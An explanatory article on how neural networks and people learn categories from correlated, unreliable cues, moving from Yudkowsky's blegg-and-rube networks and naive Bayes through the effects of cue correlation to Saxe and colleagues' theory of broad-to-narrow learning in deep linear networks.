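# How neural networks learn abstract categories from correlated, imperfect features

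## What a category, a cue and a category unit are

Categorization means treating different things as the same. Lupyan's encyclopedia entry *Categorization* (2026) distinguishes two uses for it. The first is generalization, which lets an animal with a varied diet respond in the same way to foods that share no single look or smell. The second is inference about properties not yet observed. For example, a shopper who categorizes an object as an apple can guess how it tastes and that it will bruise if dropped.

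Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition and language models, do both as well. They compute with large numbers of simple numerical units and learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The category itself is rarely among their inputs. An image network receives pixels and a language model receives pieces of text, so both have only observable properties to work with, each unreliable and most of them correlated with one another. A network may use these to build an internal state that represents the category, or one that represents something that usually accompanies it. The two kinds of state can produce the same behaviour for a long time.

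### Bleggs and rubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Disguised Queries*, collected on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs also have fur, flex slightly to the touch and are opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and a little translucent. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark and almost no rubes do. Bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, both of which have industrial uses.

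A blegg can lack any one of these properties. The supervisor calls a purple egg a blegg because it still has the shape, fur, flexibility and opacity of one. Vanadium doesn't define the category either, since it is found in about 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs, 95% of purple ones and 92% of hard ones. The 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs that contain palladium instead glow about as often as the rest. A worker should therefore sort such an object by its metal, but ignore the metal when guessing whether it glows. Yudkowsky concludes that "is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions. The metal also doesn't explain the other properties, because if it did, an egg with palladium inside would be as dark as a rube.

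A *cue* is an observable property of the input that gives some evidence about a category but is sometimes wrong. Colour, shape and metal are the cues in the example. The *category variable* is the unobserved fact of whether the object is a blegg or a rube, and the cues depend on it. *Noise* is anything that makes a cue differ from what is typical of the object's category, such as a defect in the dye. A 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele, which Lupyan describes, has the same structure. They drew patterns of dots, made training items by moving each dot a random distance, and taught people to sort the results. People never saw the original patterns in training, yet they sorted them more accurately than new distortions and almost as accurately as distortions they had already seen.

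### Two reasons why cues agree

Suppose that half the objects are bleggs and half are rubes, that 90% of bleggs and 10% of rubes are blue, and that the same percentages are egg-shaped. An object picked at random is egg-shaped with probability 0.5. A blue one is egg-shaped with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Colour is therefore good evidence about shape, although neither affects the other. They are correlated because the category influences both. Among bleggs, the probability of an egg shape is 0.9 whether the object is blue or not, so colour is no longer evidence about shape once the category is known.

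In probability terms, the category *screens off* one cue from the other, which means that the cues are conditionally independent given the category. Yudkowsky's *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008) gives a small example. X takes one of eight values and Y one of four. They are always both even or both odd, and all such pairs are equally likely. Separately, X has 3 bits of uncertainty and Y has 2, but jointly they have only 4, so each carries one bit of information about the other. Let Z be whether they are even or odd. Once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y, or I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

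The second source of agreement is *within-category correlation*, which is correlation between cues that remains once the category is known. Suppose one batch of bleggs stayed too long in a kiln and came out both purple and hard. Among bleggs, purple is now a sign of hardness. Because one accident caused both cues, a sorter who treats them as independent evidence against an object being a blegg counts that accident twice.

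Real categories usually have some of this independence. Yudkowsky's other example is the category "human", with cues such as speaking a language, wearing clothes and having ten digits. If we already know Fred is human, learning that he has lost a finger doesn't make him less likely to wear clothes. The assumption that all such cues are independent within the category is called *naive Bayes*. Yudkowsky says it "usually isn't quite true", but people use it because it saves so much work. According to *Naive Bayes*, a set of university course notes by Fleck, modelling every interaction among n variables takes on the order of 2ⁿ parameters, and assuming independence reduces this to a number proportional to n.

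### Two networks for the same egg

A unit in a neural network holds a number, its *activation*. Each connection between units multiplies the activation passing along it by another number, its *weight*, and the receiving unit adds up the products. In Read the Sequences' *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky keeps five of the cues (colour, shape, texture, luminance and interior) and gives each a unit, with positive activation for the blegg-like value and negative for the rube-like one. He then connects these units in two ways.

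Network 1 connects every cue to every other. Its weights come from Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that are often active together, so after enough bleggs and rubes all the blegg-like values support one another. For a furred, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object whose glow and metal are untested, texture and shape are +1, and Yudkowsky sets colour at −2/3. If every weight is 1, for simplicity, the luminance and interior units each receive 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3 from the three observed cues. Both turn positive and then raise each other further, until the activations reach their ceiling and stop changing. The network therefore predicts that the object glows and contains vanadium. The category "blegg" exists only as a stable state that the five activations settle into together, and no unit represents it.

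Network 2 has a sixth unit in the middle, and each cue connects only to that unit. For the same egg, the central unit receives the same 4/3 and turns positive. It then sends positive activation out to luminance and interior, so the prediction is complete after one pass in and one pass out. The central unit is a category unit and the simplest case of a *hidden unit*, one that is neither an input nor an output. Even after the worker has measured all five cues, none of the measurements corresponds to the central unit's activation. Yudkowsky points out that, with an S-shaped response and suitable weights, this network is mathematically the same as naive Bayes, and the sum at the centre is the log-odds that the object is a blegg (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is one to the probability that it is not).

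Network 2 needs far fewer connections than Network 1. It needs five instead of ten for five cues, and 100 instead of 4,950 for a hundred cues. Network 1 can also oscillate, behave chaotically or take a long time to settle. Because its units feed back into each other, a guess about the glow can return to the luminance unit and be treated as new evidence.

Network 1's extra connections let it represent correlations between features within a category. The example on Read the Sequences is a world where red objects never glow, but red furred objects otherwise have the shape and metal of bleggs. Network 1 handles this with a strong negative weight between colour and luminance, and stronger positive weights from texture to everything except luminance. Network 2 cannot handle it, because colour affects luminance only through the category unit. Fur has already pushed that unit towards "blegg", so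 the network predicts that the object glows. Yudkowsky thinks people have the same blind spot, and that a sorter would probably not notice that sea-blue objects never glow if they were scattered among a hundred others on the belt.

There are facts that neither design can represent. Suppose sea-blue colour alone is strong evidence of vanadium, and so is spheroid shape alone, but the two together always mean palladium. A unit that adds up its inputs cannot represent this, because two inputs that each favour vanadium favour it even more strongly together. The network needs another hidden unit that responds only to the combination.

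Yudkowsky said that neither network was biologically realistic but guessed that the brain is closer to the second. Readers have debated this in comments on the original post of *Neural Categories*. One thought that Network 2 would often match the world better, because a cluster of correlated cues usually has a common cause, perhaps one geological process that makes bleggs and another that makes rubes. A much later commenter thought the cortex was more like a sparse version of Network 1 and found the essay's assumptions about networks dated. Another replied that both kinds of connection exist. People recognize a cola can by its brand and infer the hidden side of the label from that, but they also know that a battered hot-pink Mercedes is unusual without having a category for it. These opinions don't settle which network the brain resembles. For artificial networks, assuming that both kinds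 of connection exist is at least a sensible default, since a large network has room for direct associations between cues and for hidden units that pool them, and you can't tell from its wiring diagram which of the two a given prediction relies on.

### From a unit to a direction

A modern network learns its weights by *gradient descent*, a procedure that calculates how the error on training examples would change with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Neither the network's designers nor this procedure reserves a unit for a category. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reviews the claim that single units store human concepts and finds the evidence for it questionable.

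The alternative is a *direction*, a fixed pattern of proportions across many units. To find how far the current activations extend along it, one multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the pattern and adds the results, the same weighted sum as before. *Categorization*, a page of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, illustrates this with face images of 256 pixels. The faces are mixed together when projected along two random directions but separate by emotion and gender along two learned ones. A single category unit is a direction that involves only one unit. Researchers call a unit or a direction a *feature* if it responds to some property of the input.

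Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) through many layers. The *residual stream* is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. *Attention* brings information from other positions into the current one, using weights that the network computes anew for each text. The counterpart of Network 2's central unit would be a direction in the residual stream. Some layers would add evidence about the category along that direction, and later layers would read the combined result.

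Researchers have two basic tools for finding out whether a category unit exists. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to those activations, made to see how it affects the output.

### When a network represents the category

A state that carries information about bleggs is easy to find, because a unit that responds to blue already does so. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the word "representation". On the loosest usage, a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture, since it correlates with all three. That usage doesn't distinguish representing "blegg" from representing "blue". Stricter usages also depend on whether the information is useful, whether later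 stages could read its format, and whether they do read it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in the behaviour.

For a category with unreliable cues, three requirements matter most. The network's state should respond correctly to combinations of cues that were absent from training. It should not depend on any one cue, so that a purple egg with fur still counts as a blegg. And later computation should use the state. The first two requirements concern what the state stands for. This issue is related to what philosophers call the problem of distal content, which *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes as the question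 of why a perception is about a snake and not about the snake-shaped impression on the retina. The third requirement is Yetman's causal condition, which a probe cannot establish. Baker and colleagues make the general point that successful linear decoding shows that information is available in a certain format, but not whether anything downstream uses it.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran an early version of all three tests on five image networks. They invented 18 classes of picture with names like "dax", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline. To test unseen combinations, they trained a probe for one feature, such as layout, on classes that differed only in that feature, and then applied it to classes with different values of the other two. Accuracy was around 75%, compared with 33% for guessing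 layout or shape and 50% for guessing outline. It rose when they trained the probe on more classes.

To test dependence on one cue, Lovering and Pavlick gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, then tested the networks on pictures in which colour varied freely. Networks pretrained on large image collections still named the right class 75% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing and about 98% when colour had carried no information in training. So a network can rely on a cue partly, as these did on colour. Lovering and Pavlick rightly caution that a naive Bayes model, which has an explicit category variable built in, could suffer a similar drop, because colour was excellent evidence during training.

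All five networks did badly on the test of use. Lovering and Pavlick edited each network's output to remove the direction that best distinguished the layouts. The layout probe's accuracy then fell to roughly chance, as it should. But the classifier that named the classes still got the layout right far more often than chance, so it apparently used a different part of the activations than the probe did. The removal method may also be at fault, because it erases only what a linear classifier can read. Removing more directions did not settle the question, because accuracy then fell for every property, including those that Lovering and Pavlick had meant to leave alone.

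## How evidence from several cues adds up, and what correlation does to the sum

Bayes' rule explains why the central unit in Yudkowsky's second network can compute log-odds by adding up its inputs. A cue's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing it on a blegg divided by the probability of seeing it on a rube. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the cue are the odds beforehand multiplied by that ratio. If the cues are independent within each category, their ratios simply multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

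log-odds of blegg = ln(prior odds) + ln(ratio of cue 1) + ln(ratio of cue 2) + …

*Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (McClelland, 2013) matches each term in this sum to a term in a network unit's computation. A unit adds a constant, its *bias*, to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the bias is the log of the prior odds and each weight is the log of a cue's likelihood ratio, the unit's total z is the log-odds of the category. Many units then pass z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve (a *sigmoid*) running from 0 to 1. This function converts log-odds into a probability, so the unit's output is the exact probability of the category given the cues.

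Suppose there are five cues, each right 80% of the time for both categories, and bleggs and rubes are equally common. A cue that points to "blegg" is four times as likely on a blegg as on a rube, so it adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the log odds of "blegg". A cue that points to "rube" subtracts 1.39. With three cues for "blegg" and two against, the total is 1.39 and the probability is 0.8, the same as from one cue. Four against one gives 4.16 and a probability of 0.985, and five out of five gives 6.93 and 0.999. An unchecked cue adds nothing. McClelland distinguishes this case from a cue that has been checked and found absent, which is itself evidence.

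With more than two categories, each has its own unit and its own total. The *softmax* function converts these totals to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each total by the sum of all the exponentials. McClelland sets an exercise with the letters T, U and I and three strokes, each of which comes out wrong 5% of the time. The input has a bar across the top, no vertical through the middle and no bar at the bottom. This would take one error if the letter were T and two if it were U or I, so the probability of T is about 0.90.

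Training can find such weights without anyone calculating them. Dawson and Gupta (2017), in *Probability matching in perceptrons*, trained single logistic units on four cues that signalled a reward with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Across 100 units, the outputs accounted for about 95% of the variance in the true reward probabilities. The weights were nearly the same as the coefficients of a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a sum of log-odds. The fit couldn't be perfect because each cue in this experiment produced the reward independently. The 0.2 and 0.4 cues together gave a reward probability of 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52, and log-odds don't add exactly under that rule. The units were least accurate when no cue was present. They gave 0.15 on average, while the true probability was 0, a value a logistic function never reaches.

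Some experiments suggest that people and animals also add up cues this way. McClelland reproduces a graph by Morton of an experiment in which people identified briefly flashed words after reading four or eight words of context. The context and the flash had additive effects on the log-odds of a correct answer. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes monkeys that saw four shapes one after another, each with a fixed log-likelihood ratio for one of two targets. The firing rate of the recorded neurons rose linearly with the sum of these ratios.

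### How much correlated cues are worth

All of this depends on the cues making their errors independently. Take n equally good cues, each with noise of variance 1, and let r be the within-category correlation between any two of them. The noise in their average has variance (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent cues has noise of variance 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of cues:

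m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, ten cues count as 2.7 independent cues and a hundred count as 3.3. The total can never exceed 1/0.3 = 3.33, however many cues are added. This is because each cue's noise has a private part, with variance 0.7, and a part common to all the cues, with variance 0.3. Averaging over more cues shrinks the private parts towards zero but doesn't change the common part.

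A unit that adds the log-odds of such cues as if they were independent becomes overconfident. If the noise is normally distributed, its total is too large by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, which is 3.7 for ten cues at r = 0.3. Evidence that should give log-odds of 1.39 and a probability of 0.8 instead gives 5.13 and 0.994. At even prior odds, a test of accuracy alone would miss this error, because multiplying the total by 3.7 doesn't change its sign, so the unit chooses the right category as often as it would with the correct total.

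The fault can change decisions when other evidence points the other way. Suppose the ten cues together justify log-odds of 1.39 for "blegg", and an independent cue that is right 90% of the time points to "rube". That cue subtracts ln 9 = 2.20, so the correct total is −0.81, which gives a blegg a probability of 0.31. The overconfident unit in effect counts the same evidence ten times, so it gets 5.13 − 2.20 = 2.93 and a probability of 0.95, even though the cue for "rube" is the stronger evidence.

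The error comes from setting each weight without regard to the other cues, not from the unit itself, since dividing each of the ten weights by 3.7 makes the output exact again. Another remedy, which McClelland suggests, is to treat highly correlated elements as a single element. He speculates that perceptual features may be groups of elements treated this way.

### Feedback that counts evidence twice

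The feedback problem in Yudkowsky's first network can also arise in a network with a category unit. Suppose a cue worth 1.39 raises the activation of the category unit, which sends support back to the cue's unit. If the cue's unit passes that support up again together with the original evidence, the total becomes 2.77. The probability then rises from 0.8 to 0.94 without any new observation, and further rounds raise it more.

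Networks with feedback can avoid this. McClelland explains a method by Pearl with the example of recognizing four-letter words. The units for each letter position send support up to the word units, which combine it across positions. Before a word unit sends support back down to a position, the method divides out the support that came from that position (a subtraction on the log scale), so the first letter receives context only from the other three. The result is exact when each variable in the model depends on at most one other, as it does here. McClelland's earlier model of letter perception, built with Rumelhart, lacked this step and got the probabilities wrong. His newer version keeps the feedback, but the network repeatedly samples one word and one letter per position, with softmax probabilities. After enough rounds, each combination of word and letters occurs in proportion to its probability.

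People may double-count too. In *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017) asked 25 patients and 25 healthy controls how likely it was that a red fish came from one of two lakes. The sizes of two baskets gave the prior odds, and the proportions of red fish in the lakes gave the evidence. If people added the two on the log-odds scale, their answers would rise with the evidence along a straight line of slope 1. Both groups departed from this line, patients much more than controls, and some slopes were steeper than 1. A model with loops that recount the evidence and the prior fitted both groups better than simple or weighted addition, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In the fitted model, patients recounted sensory evidence more than controls did. A steep slope could also mean that someone overvalues the fish proportions,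 but the slope for one source was steepest when the other was neutral, which fits mixing of the two sources better than overvaluation alone. Confidence ratings can't show where in the brain any such loop would run.

### Why a good cue can get a negative weight

When cues differ in quality as well as being correlated, the best weights can look strange. Suppose the cues are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations in both categories. The squared terms in the two categories' log-probabilities then cancel, and the log-odds are again a weighted sum. The weights are

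w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the cues' averages in the two categories and Σ is their *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each cue varies within a category and how much each pair varies together. With no correlation, each weight is the cue's difference in averages divided by its variance. If the two categories have different covariance matrices, the squared terms remain and a weighted sum of the cues is no longer enough.

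Take two cues with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The first is higher by 1 on average for bleggs and the second by 0.4, so each taken alone is evidence for "blegg". The formula gives

w₁ = (1 − 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.19
w₂ = (0.4 − 0.6 × 1) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.31

The second cue gets a negative weight even though it favours the category. Suppose the first cue is how blue an object looks and the second is how blue the belt looks beside it. Bleggs cast a slight blue reflection on the belt, but most of the variation in the belt's colour comes from a lamp that also tints the object. A very blue belt therefore mainly indicates that the lamp is making everything look blue, so the unit should discount the object's apparent colour. With unit variances, the weaker cue's weight is negative whenever its difference is less than r times the stronger cue's.

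When the two categories are equally likely, the first cue alone classifies 69.1% of objects correctly. Adding the second cue with its best weight, −0.31, raises this to 69.7%. A unit that ignores the correlation and uses weights of 1 and 0.4, as if the cues were independent, classifies 67.5% correctly, which is worse than using the first cue alone.

A simple co-occurrence rule such as Hebb's can't find the negative weight. The second cue is higher for bleggs, so its weight comes out positive whatever the first cue does. Training on prediction error works differently. For a logistic unit, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

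(correct answer − output) × cue

The error in brackets depends on all the cues at once. Early in training, both weights rise because both cues go with "blegg". Once the first weight is large, many of the remaining errors occur on rubes that looked blue because of the lamp. The output is too high for these objects and the second cue is also high, so the rule pushes the second weight down, past zero, until the error no longer correlates with either cue. The simple co-occurrence rule has no term that can remove correlations, though more elaborate versions, in which the units also inhibit one another, can remove some.

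A cue's weight is therefore a poor guide to which category the cue favors. Someone who saw the weight of −0.31 in this unit would wrongly conclude that a blue belt is a sign of a rube. Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they train linear classifiers on brain recordings. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses a correction by Haufe and colleagues, which multiplies the weights by the inputs' covariance matrix. In the example, this turns 1.19 and −0.31 into values in the ratio 1 to 0.4, the same ratio as the cues' actual differences between the categories.

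Correlations distort real weights to varying degrees. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* examined classifiers trained on activity in voxels, the small blocks into which a brain scan divides the tissue. Voxels whose noise was more correlated with that of others got larger weights. This effect was reliable across participants but very small, with an average rank correlation of 0.045.

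### Cues that change each other's meaning

Re-weighting can't help with the sea-blue spheroids, whose colour and shape each suggest vanadium but together mean palladium. Suppose each property is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive total means vanadium. If objects with neither property contain palladium, the bias b must be negative. For each property to indicate vanadium on its own, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is larger than −b, so it is also positive, and the unit wrongly classifies the sea-blue spheroids as vanadium.

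The extra hidden unit solves this by outputting 1 only when both properties are present. It can do so by adding them and comparing the sum with 1.5. If the final unit has a weight of 1 from each property, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a bias of −0.5, its total is −0.5 with neither property, 0.5 with either one alone and −0.5 with both. The final unit still only adds, but its inputs now include a new cue, "sea-blue and spheroid", with its own weight.

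How badly a single unit fails depends on how strongly the cues interact. In a second simulation, Dawson and Gupta made the reward depend on a combination of two of their four cues. When exactly one of the two cues signalled a reward with probability 0.6, the pattern just described, the unit's outputs accounted for only 28% of the variance in the true probabilities. When both cues together signalled it, they accounted for 76%. With a reward probability of 0.1, the figures were 87% and 88%. A measure of how strongly the cues depended on each other predicted 98% of the variation in fit, while the logical form of the rule predicted 25%. So when the interaction is weak, a unit that only adds can be a good approximation even where it can't be exactly right.

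A network could also have an input for every combination of cues, as an older model by Gluck and Bower does. But the number of inputs would then grow exponentially with the number of cues, a problem naive Bayes avoids, and most of the combinations carry no useful information. A hidden layer instead has a limited number of units, and training adjusts their weights to represent the combinations that reduce the error.

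### What people and networks do with correlated cues

In 1993 Kruschke reported that people learned one kind of category rule faster than another, while a standard network with one hidden layer learned both equally fast. *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* (Hanson, Caglar and Hanson, 2018) describes his experiment and responds to it. Kruschke used eight rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. Under a *filtration* rule, one of these dimensions determines the category. Under a *condensation* rule, the learner has to combine both. People learn filtration faster, especially when the dimensions are *separable* (easy to attend to one at a time) rather than *integral* (perceived together). Hanson and colleagues identify separable dimensions with uncorrelated cues and integral ones with correlated cues. Kruschke reproduced the human difference in a network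 with an adjustable attention strength for each dimension.

The network's result makes sense in terms of weighted sums. A rule that combines two dimensions needs two useful weights and a rule that uses one dimension needs only one, but gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. People, by contrast, seem to start by looking for a single dimension that works.

Hanson and colleagues repeated the rectangle task with 20 students and two networks. The students learned filtration faster, and the network with one hidden layer again showed no difference. A network with a second, smaller hidden layer did learn filtration faster, without any built-in attention. But it trained for 2,000 trials, compared with 50 for the first network, and learned far more slowly than the students. So Kruschke's result doesn't hold for every network trained by gradient descent. It is much less clear whether the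 deeper network learns filtration faster for the same reason people do.

Their other experiment used computer-generated faces, and even the network with one hidden layer learned the filtration task faster than the condensation task. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filtration categories were more distinct, which would make them easier for almost any learner. Each filtration category was a family of similar faces, while each condensation category mixed faces from both families. The average correlation between faces (not cues) in the same category was 0.89 for filtration and 0.65 for condensation.

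Solomon and Schapiro (2023), in *Structure Shapes the Representation of a Novel Category*, varied the correlations inside a category more directly. They invented animals with eleven possible properties. Every complete member of a species had the same three "core" properties and three of the other eight. In one species, those eight formed two clusters of four, and each animal took all three from the same cluster. In the other species, any three could occur together. Forty people saw animals with one property missing and chose the missing property from three options. They restored a missing core property 65.0% of the time for the clustered species and 56.6% for the other, although the core properties were equally common in both. With pictures of insects instead of word lists, the figures were 60.7% and 53.5%.

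A network with 400 hidden units, trained to reproduce each animal's properties, showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 87.5% against 84.7%. In the clustered species, its hidden activity separated the core properties from the rest more clearly and also separated the two clusters from each other. Solomon and Schapiro think this separation reduced interference between the groups. Correlation makes each additional cue less informative about the species, but here it also let the network learn groups of properties within the species, which helped it fill in missing ones.

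It's less certain that people learned in the same way as the network. They chose a property from the correct cluster only slightly more often than chance (37.3% against 33%), whereas the network reached 76.9%. People who did better at this also gained no more on the core properties. The wrong answers could also have caused the gain. Properties from the two clusters appeared as wrong answers far more often than their counterparts in the other species, and people may have learned to reject them.

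Solomon and Schapiro's third experiment removed that imbalance and replaced the unclustered species with one that had correlated pairs but no larger clusters. A hundred people watched a stream of insects showing two properties at a time while doing an unrelated task, spotting repeats. Asked afterwards to pick the three most important properties, those who had seen the clustered species chose more of the core ones. When people chose the better of two complete insects, the difference on core properties (60.4% against 55%) was not statistically reliable. On its version of this second test, the network did show a reliable difference (70.6% against 59.9%). Clusters within a category therefore helped both people and the network, but on different tests in this experiment.

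## How training finds a category that nobody labelled

The learning rule for a single logistic unit needs a correct answer for every object, so someone must already have sorted the training objects into bleggs and rubes. A network can find a category without such labels. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) explains how this happens in a network that learns only which properties each item has.

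Each item has its own input unit, which is 1 when the network receives that item and 0 otherwise. This code contains no information about the item's properties, so the canary's code differs from the salmon's exactly as much as from the oak's. Each property has its own output unit, and a layer of hidden units lies between the input and output. Gradient descent trains the network to predict each item's properties by minimizing the squared error. No input or output unit represents "animal" or "plant".

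All the units are linear, so each outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without passing it through an S-shaped function. A hidden layer doesn't let a linear network compute anything new, because multiplying by two weight matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. But it does change the course of learning.

### Four items and seven properties

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Apart from a scaling factor, the numbers below come from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018).

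| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Singular value decomposition* splits such a table into *modes*, each of which is a pattern linking a set of items to a set of properties that vary together. A mode has a number for every item, a number for every property and an overall strength, the *singular value* s. Multiplying an item's number, a property's number and s gives the mode's contribution to the cell for that item and property. Adding the contributions of all the modes gives the original table.

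Counting shared properties gives the modes of this table. The canary has three properties, and it shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. Give the animals +1 and the plants −1, then add up the canary's counts with these signs, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The salmon also gets 3, and the plants get −3. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 3, so the pattern is a mode, and its singular value is the square root, √3. Giving all four items +1 produces 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for each item, so this pattern is also a mode, with singular value √7. The other two modes contrast the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose, and each has a multiplier of 3 − 2 = 1.

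Each fact is the sum of contributions from these modes. For "the canary flies", the common mode contributes 0.25, the animal-versus-plant mode 0.25 and the canary-versus-salmon mode 0.5, for a total of 1. For "the salmon flies", the canary-versus-salmon mode contributes −0.5 instead, so the total is 0.

### Why the network learns strong modes first

Training starts from small random weights. Let c be the strength with which the first set of weights carries a mode from the input to the hidden layer, and d the strength with which the second set carries it on to the output. The network's overall strength for the mode is a = c × d, and training has to raise it to s. Gradient descent changes c in proportion to d(s − a), and d in proportion to c(s − a). If the weights start small, c and d are roughly equal, and the two rules combine into

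τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate.

The factor a makes learning slow at first, because each set of weights learns through the other and both are still tiny. The mode then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s, and levels off as a approaches s. Plotted over time, this is an S-shaped curve. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after about

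t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

A network without a hidden layer has a single strength b for each mode, which follows τ db/dt = s − b. All its modes therefore approach their final strengths at the same proportional rate, and the learning time is τ ln(s/ε). With ε = 0.01, the two formulas give these times for the four items:

| Mode | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
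| Common to all items | √7 = 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animal against plant | √3 = 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

Without a hidden layer, every mode reaches half its strength at the same time, 0.69τ, and the stronger modes take slightly longer to learn only because their final strengths are larger. With a hidden layer, the common mode reaches half strength at 1.1τ, animal against plant at 1.5τ and the two finer distinctions at 2.3τ. The order doesn't depend on these numbers. Saxe and colleagues ran their simulation with 16 hidden units, a table multiplied by 2.8 and a starting strength of 0.0001. With those settings, the formula gives half-strength times of 1.5τ, 2.2τ and 3.7τ, and the simulated curves followed the theory closely.

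In the hidden layer, an item's position along a mode's direction is its number in that mode multiplied by √a. If the starting weights are small enough, the network will for a time have learned the first two modes but not the other two. During that time, the canary and the salmon produce the same hidden activations, as do the oak and the rose, so the hidden layer represents whether something is an animal or a plant but not which one. The direction that separates animals from plants usually runs across many hidden units, and a network with different starting weights spreads it over them differently.

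An item's number in a mode is also a weighted sum of its properties. On the animal–plant mode, moving has a weight of 0.577 and flying 0.289. The canary has both properties, so its sum is 0.866, and dividing by √3 gives its number, 0.5. A category unit that adds up cues would have put the canary in the same place, but this network receives only the canary's identity code. It computed the sum during training and stored the result in the canary's weights.

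Once the network has such a state, it can easily learn a name for it. Saxe and colleagues teach the network a new property of one item by training only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output unit. The network then predicts the property for other items in proportion to how similar their hidden activations are to the first item's. If the canary gets a new property when the network has learned only the first two modes, the prediction is 1 for the salmon and 0.21 for each plant. After full training, it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for each plant. They compare this to children, who extend a new fact to distantly related things when young but only to closer relatives when older.

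Learning in stages also causes temporary errors. The first two modes both raise the prediction that the salmon flies, and the network learns the mode that cancels their effect later. With ε = 0.01, this prediction rises to about 0.30 at 1.8τ before it falls back towards 0. With smaller starting weights, the peak gets closer to 0.5. The total error falls throughout, because the same weight changes improve other predictions by more. Saxe and colleagues suggest this as a model of false beliefs that children can't have learned from experience, such as the belief that worms have bones. Their network without a hidden layer never makes such errors.

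Researchers saw this order of learning in simulations long before they had a theory of it. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) built on a network by David Rumelhart, who had simplified an earlier design by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton made the internal representations in his first version, from 1981, by hand because the field had no method for learning them. In Rogers and McClelland's simulations, a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. They used *coherent covariation*, the tendency of groups of properties to vary together across items, to explain both this order and why some categories are easier to learn than others. Saxe and colleagues rebuilt much of this work in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The two networks learn in the same order, which suggests but doesn't prove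 that they do so for the same reason.

### How general the order is

Networks learn broad distinctions first in a large family of cases. Saxe and colleagues model a taxonomy as a tree in which every property starts with a random value at the root and has a small chance of flipping along each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore agree on most properties, and broader distinctions always have larger singular values. With eight items, two branches at every fork and a flip probability of 0.15, the singular values for the three levels of distinction, from broadest to finest, are in the ratio 1.22 to 1.00 to 0.71.

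With other data, the network can learn a narrower category before a broader one. People often learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", before those above and below it. The theory can reproduce this if middle-level categories differ enough from each other. In a regularly branching tree, the formula in the supplement implies that the network learns to separate birds from fish before it separates animals from plants only if birds are less similar to fish than to trees, which is unlikely in a real taxonomy. Saxe and colleagues point out that the middle-level advantage mostly appears in naming tasks with older children and adults, so it needn't contradict a broad-to-narrow order in infants.

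The training method also affects how quickly and in what order a network learns modes. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a six-layer linear network learned five modes from strongest to weakest. When each update used only a random sample of the data, the network still learned in stages, but each mode took longer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified relative of the Muon optimizer, which makes all unfinished modes grow at the same absolute speed. Weak modes then finish first because they have less far to grow. In the four-item example, such a network would finish separating the canary from the salmon before it finished separating animals from plants.

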